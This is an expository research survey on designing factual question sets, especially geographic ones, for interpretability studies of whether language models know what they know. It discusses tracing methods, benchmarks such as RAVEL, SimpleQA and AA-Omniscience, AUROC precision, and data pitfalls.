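A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It can guess, or infer from a Japanese-sounding name that a person was born in Japan. So far, such answers have counted as signs of recall. Saynova and colleagues built sets of prompts to separate these guesses and inferences from exact recall and from generic text completion, where no fact is involved. They made one set each for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

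The factual prompts cover seven relations, including place of birth and "is the capital of", with at least five wordings of each. Every wording ends with the answer, and nearly all begin with the subject. An answer counted as confident if it was among a model's three most probable continuations for at least five wordings. The examples below come from GPT-2 XL.

| Process | How they selected the items | Example |
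|---|---|---|
| Generic completion | Openings of Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word, not a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → "book" |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects; the answer is of the right type but appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (it was Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects; the answer is confident and a filter detects one kind of bias | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
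| Exact recall | Well-known real subjects; the answer is confident and correct, and no filter detects a bias | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Wikipedia page views determined which subjects counted as well known. The bias filters checked whether the answer repeated part of the name, whether the model associated the name itself with the place in the answer, and whether the model gave the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject. For GPT-2 XL, this left 1,322 prompts for exact recall, but they covered only 191 different facts.

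The researchers then corrupted the subject and restored activations one place at a time. For exact recall, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, as earlier tracing studies had reported for facts in general. For guesswork and generic completion, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, while for heuristics no single place was decisive.

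They also blocked the last position from attending to the subject's positions, nine layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 80 per cent for exact recall, about 40 per cent for guesswork and 7 per cent for generic completion. It caused essentially no drop for heuristics.

When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three kinds of factual prompt in roughly equal numbers, the average again looked like exact recall, although about two thirds of the items did not show that pattern on their own. A researcher who traces a mixed set could therefore draw a conclusion that is wrong for most of its items. This may have affected earlier work. Of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, taken from a collection often used for tracing, they estimated that only about 478 involved exact recall, while another 510 showed signs of heuristics.

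It is less certain that the four patterns reflect four different processes. All of the heuristics prompts have invented subjects and all of the exact-recall prompts have well-known ones, so some of the contrast may just be between familiar and unfamiliar names. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the process from the tracing results, and it was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. But some of that accuracy could come from detecting whether a name was familiar. The researchers also found that the patterns depend on how probable the answer is, and they describe their bias filters as leaky.

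GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that no filter flagged as biased, and 938 of them came from the relation "is the capital of". The name filter worked only for people's names. Saynova and colleagues suspect that town names also hint at their countries, which seems very likely. A model could then place a town correctly from its name alone, without having learned anything about the town, so a right answer to even the simplest geographic question may not be recall.

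### Why a single fact is still hard to explain

Even when a model recalls a fact exactly, finding where this happens doesn't explain how it happens. Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* posts describe an attempt to learn both for a very simple task, recalling the sports played by 1,500 athletes. The model was Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The team removed parts of the network, checked whether it still worked, and narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.) Given the two tokens of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the sport. But they contain about 50,000 neurons, and the team could not explain how those neurons look up the sport.

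The fourth post argues that this failure should not have been surprising. Researchers usually explain a network by breaking its computation into meaningful steps. For example, a network that recognises objects in images may first detect edges, which help it recognise many different objects. The post calls such general properties macrofeatures, and calls properties specific to one example, such as "is LeBron James", microfeatures.

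Pure memorisation has no useful macrofeatures. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If a general property did help, the task would no longer be pure memorisation. Computing meaningful intermediate steps would therefore not help the network reach the answer, and there may be none for a researcher to find.

A researcher can always describe the network completely by making a table for each neuron that lists its output for every athlete. One neuron's table might list 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's answer is then a sum of such tables. This description is exact, but it only restates which answers the network gives.

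The argument is strongest for facts with no pattern, and few real facts are like that. Google DeepMind calls the intermediate case "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are an example, because adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. The athletes' sports were not pure memorisation either, since the last token of a name gave some information about the sport. The countries of cities are probably further from pure memorisation, because a town's name can reveal a lot about its country. A researcher might find meaningful steps for the part that follows a rule, but by the same argument not for the exceptions.

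The conclusion also rests on one unsuccessful attempt with one fairly small model, and the team suggests other kinds of explanation, such as tracing an answer back to the training data that produced it. Still, the conclusion is a good reason to study self-knowledge without first explaining the lookup. Researchers can treat the lookup as a closed box and ask what differs afterwards between cities the model places correctly and cities it doesn't.

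### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have already built large question sets that meet most of these requirements. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and 150 templates for asking about them. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

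A question set can test whether a method isolates one attribute of a subject. For example, the researcher runs "Paris is in the continent of" and patches in part of the activations from "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", that part affects the continent. The researcher then applies the same patch to "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French", and if it answers "Japanese", the patch has changed the language as well. A method's score is the average of how often it changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone.

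In Llama2-7B, overwriting all the activations at the last token of the name scored only about 40 per cent, because this changes everything about the subject at once. The best method scored 60 per cent on subjects it had not seen in training and 66 per cent on new templates. Country and language were especially hard to separate. A similar problem could arise with self-knowledge. If patching a city's name changes a model's claim to know the country, the cause may be some other fact about the city that the patch also changed.

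RAVEL also shows why a set needs many subjects. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama2-7B to read a city's attributes from the activations at the end of its name. The probe for country was right every time on new templates with the same cities, but only 78 per cent of the time on new cities. The accuracy of the probe for longitude fell from 100 to 13 per cent. The probes had evidently memorised much of what they seemed to read from the activations. A probe that separates known from unknown cities could do the same, so the researcher has to test it on cities that were not in its training data.

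For their experiments, however, Huang and colleagues used only the 800 cities and 90 templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, with an average accuracy of 97.1 per cent. They wanted to understand why models succeed, and they did not want the comparison to depend on how different methods behave when the model is wrong. Both reasons are sensible, but the filter removed 2,752 cities, including many that a test of self-knowledge would need.

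The removed cities also shouldn't all be treated as unknown. The ranking used accuracy over all the templates, so Llama2-7B may have given the right country for a city but the wrong longitude. Anyone reusing RAVEL to test self-knowledge should start from the full list of cities and run a new baseline test for the relation in question.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark applies an even stricter filter in one of its two parts, which tests how well methods locate a particular variable inside a network, such as the carried digit in an addition. This part includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Mueller and colleagues discard every item where the model gives a wrong answer to the original input or to any of the alternative inputs used for patching.

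The effect on a balanced set would be severe. Suppose a model places 60 per cent of cities correctly and the researcher pairs cities at random. Both answers are right in about 36 per cent of the pairs, and only these would be kept. Both are wrong in 16 per cent. The other 48 per cent combine a known city with an unknown one. These are the pairs in which a patch could show whether activations from the known city make the model more likely to claim that it can answer. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining a model's failures as a possible extension of the benchmark.

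## Making questions hard enough to produce errors

To pair a known city with an unknown one, the designer needs cities that the model gets wrong, and simple questions often produce few of them. The designer has to decide how many errors the study needs, then make the questions harder while keeping the simple form that tracing depends on.

### How many errors are enough

An AUROC from a few hundred questions is only an estimate. Fresh questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) describes the typical size of that variation. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, the 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil, includes a formula for it. For R right answers, W wrong answers and a true AUROC of A:

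SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (W − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (R × W) }

Q1 is the chance that two randomly chosen right answers both received higher confidence than one randomly chosen wrong answer. Q2 is the chance that one right answer received higher confidence than two wrong ones. Nobody knows these values before running the test, so Hanley and McNeil approximate them from A:

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

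If a model answers 360 of 400 questions correctly and has a true AUROC of 0.70, then A(1 − A) is 0.21, Q1 − A² is 0.04846 and Q2 − A² is 0.08647. The numerator is 0.21 + 359 × 0.04846 + 39 × 0.08647, or about 20.98. Dividing by 360 × 40 gives 0.00146, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.038. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of correct answers out of 400.

| Right | Wrong | Standard error | Range holding about 95% of scores |
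|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | 4 | 0.111 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| 360 | 40 | 0.038 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 320 | 80 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 120 | 280 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.048 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

With only 4 errors, the range includes 0.5, so the test can't distinguish a model with a fairly good sense of what it knows from a model with none. Too few right answers cause the same problem. Under the formula, having only 40 right answers is somewhat worse than having only 40 wrong ones, but this difference comes from an assumption about how the confidences are distributed and may not hold for a particular model.

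Adding easy questions hardly improves precision. If the model still makes only 4 errors, the standard error stays at about 0.11 however many more questions it answers correctly. Matching the precision of 200 right and 200 wrong answers takes about 860 questions for a model with 90 per cent accuracy and about 7,300 for one with 99 per cent accuracy.

Very high accuracy is a problem even in a large set, because mistakes in the answer key then make up a larger share of the model's apparent errors. Suppose 3 per cent of the key is wrong. If a model truly answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, the key marks about 15 of those answers wrong, out of 515 apparent errors. If it truly answers 900 correctly, the key marks about 27 of them wrong, out of 127 apparent errors, or about one in five. The model may well have given those 27 answers high confidence, which would make it look worse at judging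 its own answers than it is.

With 400 questions, the standard error stays at or below 0.03 for any accuracy from 30 to 80 per cent. Aiming for 40 to 70 per cent is safer, because accuracy will shift a little between a trial run and the final test, and the researcher will probably have to drop some questions that the model answers inconsistently.

### Harder questions in the same form

A designer can make a simple question harder in at least four ways that keep it to one subject, one relation and one answer.

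| Change | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer subject | Which country does Lyon lie in? | Which country does Gweru lie in? |
| Less often stated relation | Which country does Tarija lie in? | Which river does Tarija lie on? |
| More precise answer | Which country does Gweru lie in? | Which province does Gweru lie in? |
| Closer wrong options | Does Maradi lie in Niger or Japan? | Does Maradi lie in Niger or Nigeria? |

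For tracing, the best way to make a question harder is to choose a rarer subject, because the template and the type of answer stay the same and one set can hold both easy and hard questions. Choosing a relation that is stated less often requires a new template, which the whole set should then use. If a set mixes country questions that are mostly known with river questions that are mostly unknown, the word "river" is enough to predict that a question is hard.

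Asking for more precise answers, such as a province instead of a country, reduces lucky guesses because there are more possible answers. But precise answers also tend to be longer, which makes them harder to read from the next token, and they produce near misses that the researcher has to classify.

Closer answer options keep the output short but lead to more lucky guesses. With two options, a model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 80 per cent right, so a quarter of its right answers are luck. With four options, it will get about 70 per cent right, and one in seven of its right answers is luck. The options also include the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

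Adding steps or tricky wording also produces errors quickly, but it changes the form of the questions. *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Pinocchio, a collection of 20,713 questions that models answer with "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". Some require combining several facts, some contain a fact edited to deceive a model, and others concern facts that have changed over time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best model in the study, scored 47.0 per cent overall. A model that always answered "No" would score about 41 per cent, based on the collection's answer counts.

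The set is hard, but when a question combines several facts, an error doesn't show where the model went wrong, as with the answer "franc" for Lyon's currency. The correct answer to 3,608 of the questions is "Not Sure Enough" because the source material doesn't settle them. A model that gives this answer may have recognised that, or may just have lacked the relevant fact.

### Rarer subjects: PopQA and a recent check

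The best-known evidence that rare subjects are harder comes from PopQA. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built this question set from facts drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database, for 16 relations, with one question template for each. The paper tested ten models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families on these questions.

Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity in almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15 and 16 per cent correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 model answered 19 per cent correctly.

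The "country" relation was an exception, as accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity. The researchers attributed this to clues in the names, as Saynova and colleagues suspected for towns, so asking which country an obscure town is in may not produce many errors. In relations with few possible answers, such as colour, models also tended to give the most common answer ("red"), which is sometimes right by luck.

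The models in that study are now outdated, but *Beyond Questions* (2026) includes a more recent check on 600 entities in three popularity bands. It measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, whereas PopQA uses Wikipedia page views. Recall is the share of the reference facts that a model produces, and precision is the share of the model's statements that are correct. The figures below run from the least to the most popular band.

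| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.43 |

DeepSeek V3.2 shows the older pattern on both measures. GPT-5.4 produces more of the facts about popular entities, but its statements about them are slightly less accurate. Llama 4 Scout hardly changes. The test differs too much from PopQA to count as a strict replication, but it shows that popularity doesn't work equally well as a difficulty setting for every model. Using popularity also has a side effect that designers must deal with later, since a model can judge popularity from the name without using what it knows.

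### SimpleQA and its correction

For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had answered incorrectly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A human annotator wrote a question with a reference answer and looked at the four models' replies. If all four were correct, the annotator had to write another question. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 so that the set would also contain some questions easy enough to be useful for smaller models.

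Each question needed a single undisputed answer that would not change. Annotators therefore asked "which city" instead of "where", and named the season when they asked about a character in a television series. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions. After examining the disagreements, the team estimated that about 3 per cent of the set had real faults.

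This produced plenty of errors. GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent correctly and 60.8 per cent wrongly, and o1-preview, the best model in the study, answered 42.7 per cent correctly. Wei and colleagues describe the set as a test of whether models "know what they know", and its accuracy range suits that purpose. The set is less well suited to tracing because its questions share no template. A typical question asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and the next might ask when an album was certified gold.

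In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more faults in the original set, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut it to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source, had conflicting sources, or came from websites that restrict automated use of their pages. They also balanced the topics and types of answer.

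For a study of internals, 119 questions of one type are useful, so a designer shouldn't copy that part of the clean-up. However, the Hanley and McNeil formula treats every question as independent, and a model that never learned founding dates for that part of Colombia will fail on most of the 119. They therefore provide less information than 119 independent observations would. The subjects in a uniform template should come from many regions and sources to reduce this problem.

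Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, so any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as right for Lilongwe. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without any change in its replies. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Requiring precise answers makes questions harder, but some of the added errors come from how the answers are marked.

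*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another set of factual questions filtered for difficulty, and sensibly requires that Wikipedia support every answer, so the facts were probably in the tested models' training data. Without such a rule, a designer can make a set difficult by choosing facts that barely appear anywhere. Questions about those facts produce errors, but they mostly test whether a model can tell that a question is extremely obscure.

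### A penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised ambiguous ones and filtered them for difficulty, using the results of models from several companies. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The score then deducts a point for each wrong answer:

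Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals add nothing to the index. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right on 39 per cent of the questions, tied for the best result. It gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it did not get right, or about 49 per cent of the whole set, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on only 36 per cent but had the best index, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

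The penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but the index still mixes knowledge with self-knowledge. A model that answers every question and gets 70 per cent right scores 40, although it has shown no awareness of its gaps. A model that answers only 40 per cent of the questions, all correctly, and declines the rest gets the same score.

Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis later recorded 57 per cent accuracy for GPT-5.5 on the original questions, then removed those that had become too easy. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October 2026, at 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than it looks.

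AA-Omniscience gives models no tools. This matters because Haas and colleagues report that models with tools are nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified, while the best model without tools answered 55.3 per cent of questions correctly. A commercial model with web search would therefore make hardly any errors on such a set, and those would reflect the search more than the model's memory. Comparing published scores requires first checking whether the models had tools.

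Allowing a model to decline can also leave too few errors to analyse. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4 per cent of the questions it did not get right. If a model like that answered half of a set correctly, it would get 2 per cent of the whole set wrong, and an AUROC based on its attempted answers would again depend on very few errors. The baseline test therefore has to require an answer to every question, and a separate run can offer the option to decline.

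### Questions chosen because a model failed them

When a researcher runs a model on a large pool of questions and keeps the ones it gets wrong, some of those errors are due to chance. Suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, always gets 200 wrong, and answers each of the other 300 correctly half of the time. In one run it makes about 350 errors, and the researcher keeps those questions. On a second run, the same model answers about 75 of them correctly, which raises its accuracy on the set from zero to about 21 per cent.

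The set is also unfair to that model. A second model could also get 650 of the original 1,000 questions right but share only 200 of the first model's 350 errors. It would then score 43 per cent on the selected questions, twice the first model's score on the retest, and look far more knowledgeable.

Wei and colleagues recognised this risk and checked for it with Claude models, which had played no part in selecting the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent of SimpleQA correctly, less than GPT-4o, so the questions were hard for more than just OpenAI's models. But Claude declined 35 per cent of the questions and got 44.5 per cent of the rest right, while GPT-4o got 38.0 per cent of those it attempted right. Claude's higher accuracy on attempted questions could be because it declined those it was more likely to get wrong, because the questions were selected against OpenAI's models,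 or both.

For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original set, while most models changed by less than 2 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, although neither was used in the filtering. Both are close successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may share some of its gaps. The clean-up changed the set in other ways too, so the evidence that filtering caused these larger drops is suggestive at best.

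Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects faulty questions. If the answer key wrongly lists a town's country as Chad, every model that gives the right country is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Designers who filter for difficulty should check the answer key for the remaining questions much more carefully than they would for a random sample.

Trial runs are better for choosing a kind of question than for choosing individual questions. The researcher could test 100 towns from each of several popularity bands, find the bands where the model is right 40 to 70 per cent of the time, and draw new towns from those bands. That way, no town enters the set because of a lucky or unlucky answer. If the researcher has to select individual questions, for instance because good ones are scarce, the final labels should come from separate runs.

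### Difficulty for a particular model

Human judgement is a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* describes a game in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The study used SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because recent models scored only about 30 per cent on the first and under 50 per cent on the second. In one analysis, the model passed on the science questions that people had rated as harder more often, but it was no less accurate on them. Choosing questions by those ratings would therefore not have produced more errors.

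Published sets also mostly target the strongest models, whereas tracing needs open weights and often a smaller model. GPT-4o-mini answered only 8.6 per cent of SimpleQA correctly, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Having so few right answers makes AUROC estimates less precise. With 1,000 questions and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.030 for a model that gets 10 per cent right and 0.016 for one that gets half right. A small open model may need questions about towns that a frontier model would find trivial. If a study uses one list for models of very different sizes, the list should cover a wide range of difficulty so that each model gets enough questions right and enough wrong.

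Hard questions become too easy as models improve. Researchers once considered TriviaQA hard, and OpenAI built SimpleQA because TriviaQA no longer challenged models. Artificial Analysis had to remove questions from AA-Omniscience less than a year after introducing it. Scores on a changed question set can't be compared directly with earlier results, so it is worth rerunning older models on the new set or keeping a fixed block of questions in every edition.

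A large reserve of unpublished questions makes renewal easier. Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of their questions, because developers could otherwise train models on the full set. On the October 2026 version, models' average scores on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other, so there is no sign yet that the release has distorted the results. A question set for studying a single open-weight model needs less upkeep. The model's weights don't change, so questions that start at the right difficulty stay there until the researcher moves on to another model.

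## Building a question set from geographic facts

Databases of places can supply many fresh questions. GeoNames, which is free, has a file of the world's towns and cities with more than 500 inhabitants, and Wikidata covers many of the same places. A relation such as "lies in the country" therefore applies to tens of thousands of subjects, and the answer is usually a name of one to three words. The subjects range from Paris to towns that few people outside the district have heard of, so questions from one template can vary widely in difficulty.

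The databases also list coordinates, so the researcher can measure how far off a wrong answer is. Osh is in Kyrgyzstan, a few kilometres from the Uzbek border, so a model that places it in Uzbekistan has made a small error. A model that places it in Peru has probably learned nothing about its location.

### Which relations to use

Few accuracy figures have been published for single geographic relations. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most useful, although it mainly studied how models generalise from examples. As a preliminary check, it tested five models on yes-or-no questions about 500 prominent cities, such as whether Kinshasa is a capital. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all now much weaker than the best models. The F1 ranges below come from that paper and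 run from the worst of the five models to the best. Entries marked "est." are rough guesses at the share of correct answers, which a designer should check in a pilot.

| Relation | Answer | Lucky guess | Stability | Ambiguity | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 1–3 words | Likely, by naming the largest city | Capitals occasionally move | Some countries have two | Easy: est. over 95%; F1 0.60–0.95 for "is it a capital?" |
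| Country of a city | 1–3 words | Rare, unless the name gives a hint | High | Shared names, disputed land | Easy for cities; est. 30–70% for small towns |
| First-level region of a town | 1–3 words | Perhaps 1 in 20 if the model knows the country | Reforms redraw regions | Several spellings | Hard: est. 10–60% |
| Continent | 1–2 words | About 1 in 6 or better | High | Russia and Turkey span two | Easy: F1 0.84–0.98 |
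| Hemisphere, north or south | 1 word | At least 1 in 2 | Fixed | Cities on the equator | Easy: F1 0.96–0.99 for north, 0.62–0.93 for south |
| Latitude | Number | Depends on the accepted range | Fixed | Which point in the city | Medium: est. 30–70% within one degree |
| Population | Number | 1 in 2 for "above or below" | Changes every year | City or metropolitan area | Hard: est. under 30% within a tenth; F1 0.70–0.87 for "10 million or more?" |
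| Elevation | Number | Likely for ports | Fixed | Which point; metres or feet | Hard: est. 20–50% within 50 metres |
| Shared border of two countries | Yes or no | At least 1 in 2 | High | Overseas territories | Easy: est. over 90% |

The high scores for the northern hemisphere are weak evidence of knowledge. Of the 500 cities, 449 lie north of the equator, so a model that always answered "yes" would have 449 hits, no misses and 51 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.95. Always answering "yes" for the southern hemisphere would give an F1 of only 0.19, so the scores there are much stronger evidence of knowledge.

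Relations with only two possible answers are unsuitable for the main set because a model can get too many of them right by luck. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but most take several tokens, and the range accepted as correct affects which items count as known, as it does for the question about Lilongwe's longitude in SimpleQA Verified.

There are only about 195 countries, so a model that is 95 per cent accurate on their capitals would make about ten errors, too few for a stable AUROC. It is better to ask for a town's country or its first-level region (a state, province or department), because both questions have short answers and thousands of possible subjects. The researcher can also ask both questions about the same town, to find towns whose country a model knows but whose region it doesn't.

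### Traps in the data

Saynova and colleagues suspected that a town's name gives clues to its country. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a place's name alone predicts its location. Without using a language model, Garg trained simple predictors on the sequences of two to four characters in each name. The predicted coordinates had an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places within the United States. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

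A designer can train a similar classifier to guess a town's country from the letters of its name, then flag every town the classifier places correctly. Deleting all the flagged towns would be excessive, since the language model may still know where they are. But if most of the model's correct answers are for flagged towns, the baseline test is measuring the ability to guess from spelling as much as memory. Names that suggest the wrong country are especially useful. Blumenau has a German name but is in Brazil, so a model that places it correctly is unlikely to have used the name.

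Many places also share a name. Hyderabad is a large city in both India and Pakistan, and Tripoli could be in Libya or Lebanon. Padmanabhan's team removed such names by hand, excluding cities whose names are also common words (Nice), countries (Luxembourg), personal names (Victoria) or the names of similarly important cities (Newcastle). Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, needed a rule that a program could apply to tens of thousands of places. In their set of American places, the most common duplicate was Washington County, with 31 examples. They dropped cities and counties with duplicate names, except any with at least twice the population of the next largest place with that name.

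The population rule is reasonable but imperfect, because a small town can be more famous than a large one. Adding a detail such as the state to the name is worse, because in a question about the place's state or country it would give the answer or a strong hint. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set originally came with a state or province attached, such as "Dallas County, Iowa", which they rewrote as "Iowa's Dallas County". This suited their study, because they read activations at the end of the name and did not want the last word to be a state.

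Some questions about borders and capitals have no single, stable answer. Which country Simferopol belongs to is disputed, because Russia controls Crimea but most countries regard it as part of Ukraine. Bolivia has a constitutional capital, Sucre, and a seat of government, La Paz. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty in 1997 to a city now called Astana, which was officially Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. Texts from these periods name different capitals, so an error by a model trained on them may reflect the age of the texts. Regions also change. In 2016, France merged its 22 mainland regions into 13, and Lyon's region, Rhône-Alpes, became part of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes.

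People often mistake a country's largest city for its capital, and models may do so too. A model that only vaguely remembers the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney". In most countries, guessing the largest city gives the right answer, so the baseline test would label those capitals as known. A related bias appeared in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, labeled only with a number. When the unnamed city was Ankara, the trained model took it to be Istanbul, even when the training included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The paper therefore used very well-known cities such as Paris and Tokyo. A designer who wants errors could ask only about capitals that are not their country's largest city, but this leaves only a few dozen countries.

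A city's population depends on where its boundary is drawn. In GeoNames, the most populous cities are Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos and Istanbul, counting one city per country. The database that Padmanabhan and colleagues used lists New York as having at least 10 million people, which is true of the metropolitan area but not of the city itself. Some of the lower scores in their study were on the question about 10 million inhabitants, perhaps partly because the models and the answer key used different definitions. Elevation is also ambiguous. The centre of La Paz is about 3,600 metres above sea level, but the adjoining city of El Alto is above 4,000.

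The databases and the text that models learn from both cover the world unevenly. Gurnee and Tegmark selected places from English Wikipedia with at least 5,000 page views over three years. They warn that this favours the English-speaking world and that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the set than any other country. Of the 500 prominent cities, 178 are in North America and 24 in South America. If most of the known items are in rich, English-speaking countries and most of the unknown ones are in Africa and Central Asia, a model can appear to have self-knowledge just by being less confident about those regions.

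*Connecting the Dots* repeatedly chose a country at random and took its most populous city not yet chosen. This gives each country a fair share of the questions but doesn't make the cities equally familiar to a model. A German town of 20,000 people probably appears in far more English text than a town of the same size in Chad. A model may also have seen a Kyrgyz town's name mostly in Cyrillic and fail on the transliterated name. A low score on such towns may therefore result more from the language of the question than from the model not knowing the fact.

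### Answer options that give the answer away

Using nearby countries as the wrong options can make a multiple-choice question too easy, although they seem the obvious choice for a hard one. In *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances, then asked which country a city identified only by a number was in and offered five options. When the wrong options were the countries closest to the right one, the question was too easy "even for a non-fined-tuned model", which had never seen the distances and could not know which city the number stood for.

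The model had a strong tendency to choose the country surrounded by the others. If the right answer is France and the other options are the countries around it, the model can choose France without knowing anything about the city.

The researchers fixed this by building the options around a different country. For Paris, they took Belgium as the centre and offered its neighbours: the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Belgium was not an option, so the right answer was no longer at the centre. They also used all 120 orders of the five options, so a preference for a particular letter does not affect the average.

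The paper gives no accuracy for the rejected version, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. But anyone can easily repeat the check by replacing each town's name with a meaningless label and running the questions again. With five options, the model should be right about 20 per cent of the time, and a much higher score means the options reveal the answer.

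For a free-form version, the researchers asked for the country's two-letter code, such as FR for France. Codes are short, have only one spelling, and distinguish Niger (NE) from Nigeria (NG). But they also require the model to recall the code, and a model may know that a town is in Switzerland without knowing that the code is CH. Country names with a list of accepted variants are safer for a test of self-knowledge.

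### How models represent places

Research on how language models represent the locations of places affects how a designer should divide the question set. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on the activations of GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the predictions were accurate enough to identify the continent but not much more.

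For comparison, Liétard and colleagues ran the same test on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Word2Vec often had the smallest error, and GPT-2 generally had the largest. Probes that classified whether two countries share a border were right 81 to 87 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent when the labels were shuffled. They concluded that the models had learned limited geographic information, although the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

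Gurnee and Tegmark tested larger models, running the names of 39,585 cities, landmarks and natural features through Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. On places held out of training, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and levelled off. For places in New York City, R² was only 0.22 to 0.36.

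Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't contain one. The activations might only indicate which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates during training and put every French place in the middle of France. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the score worsened from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out.

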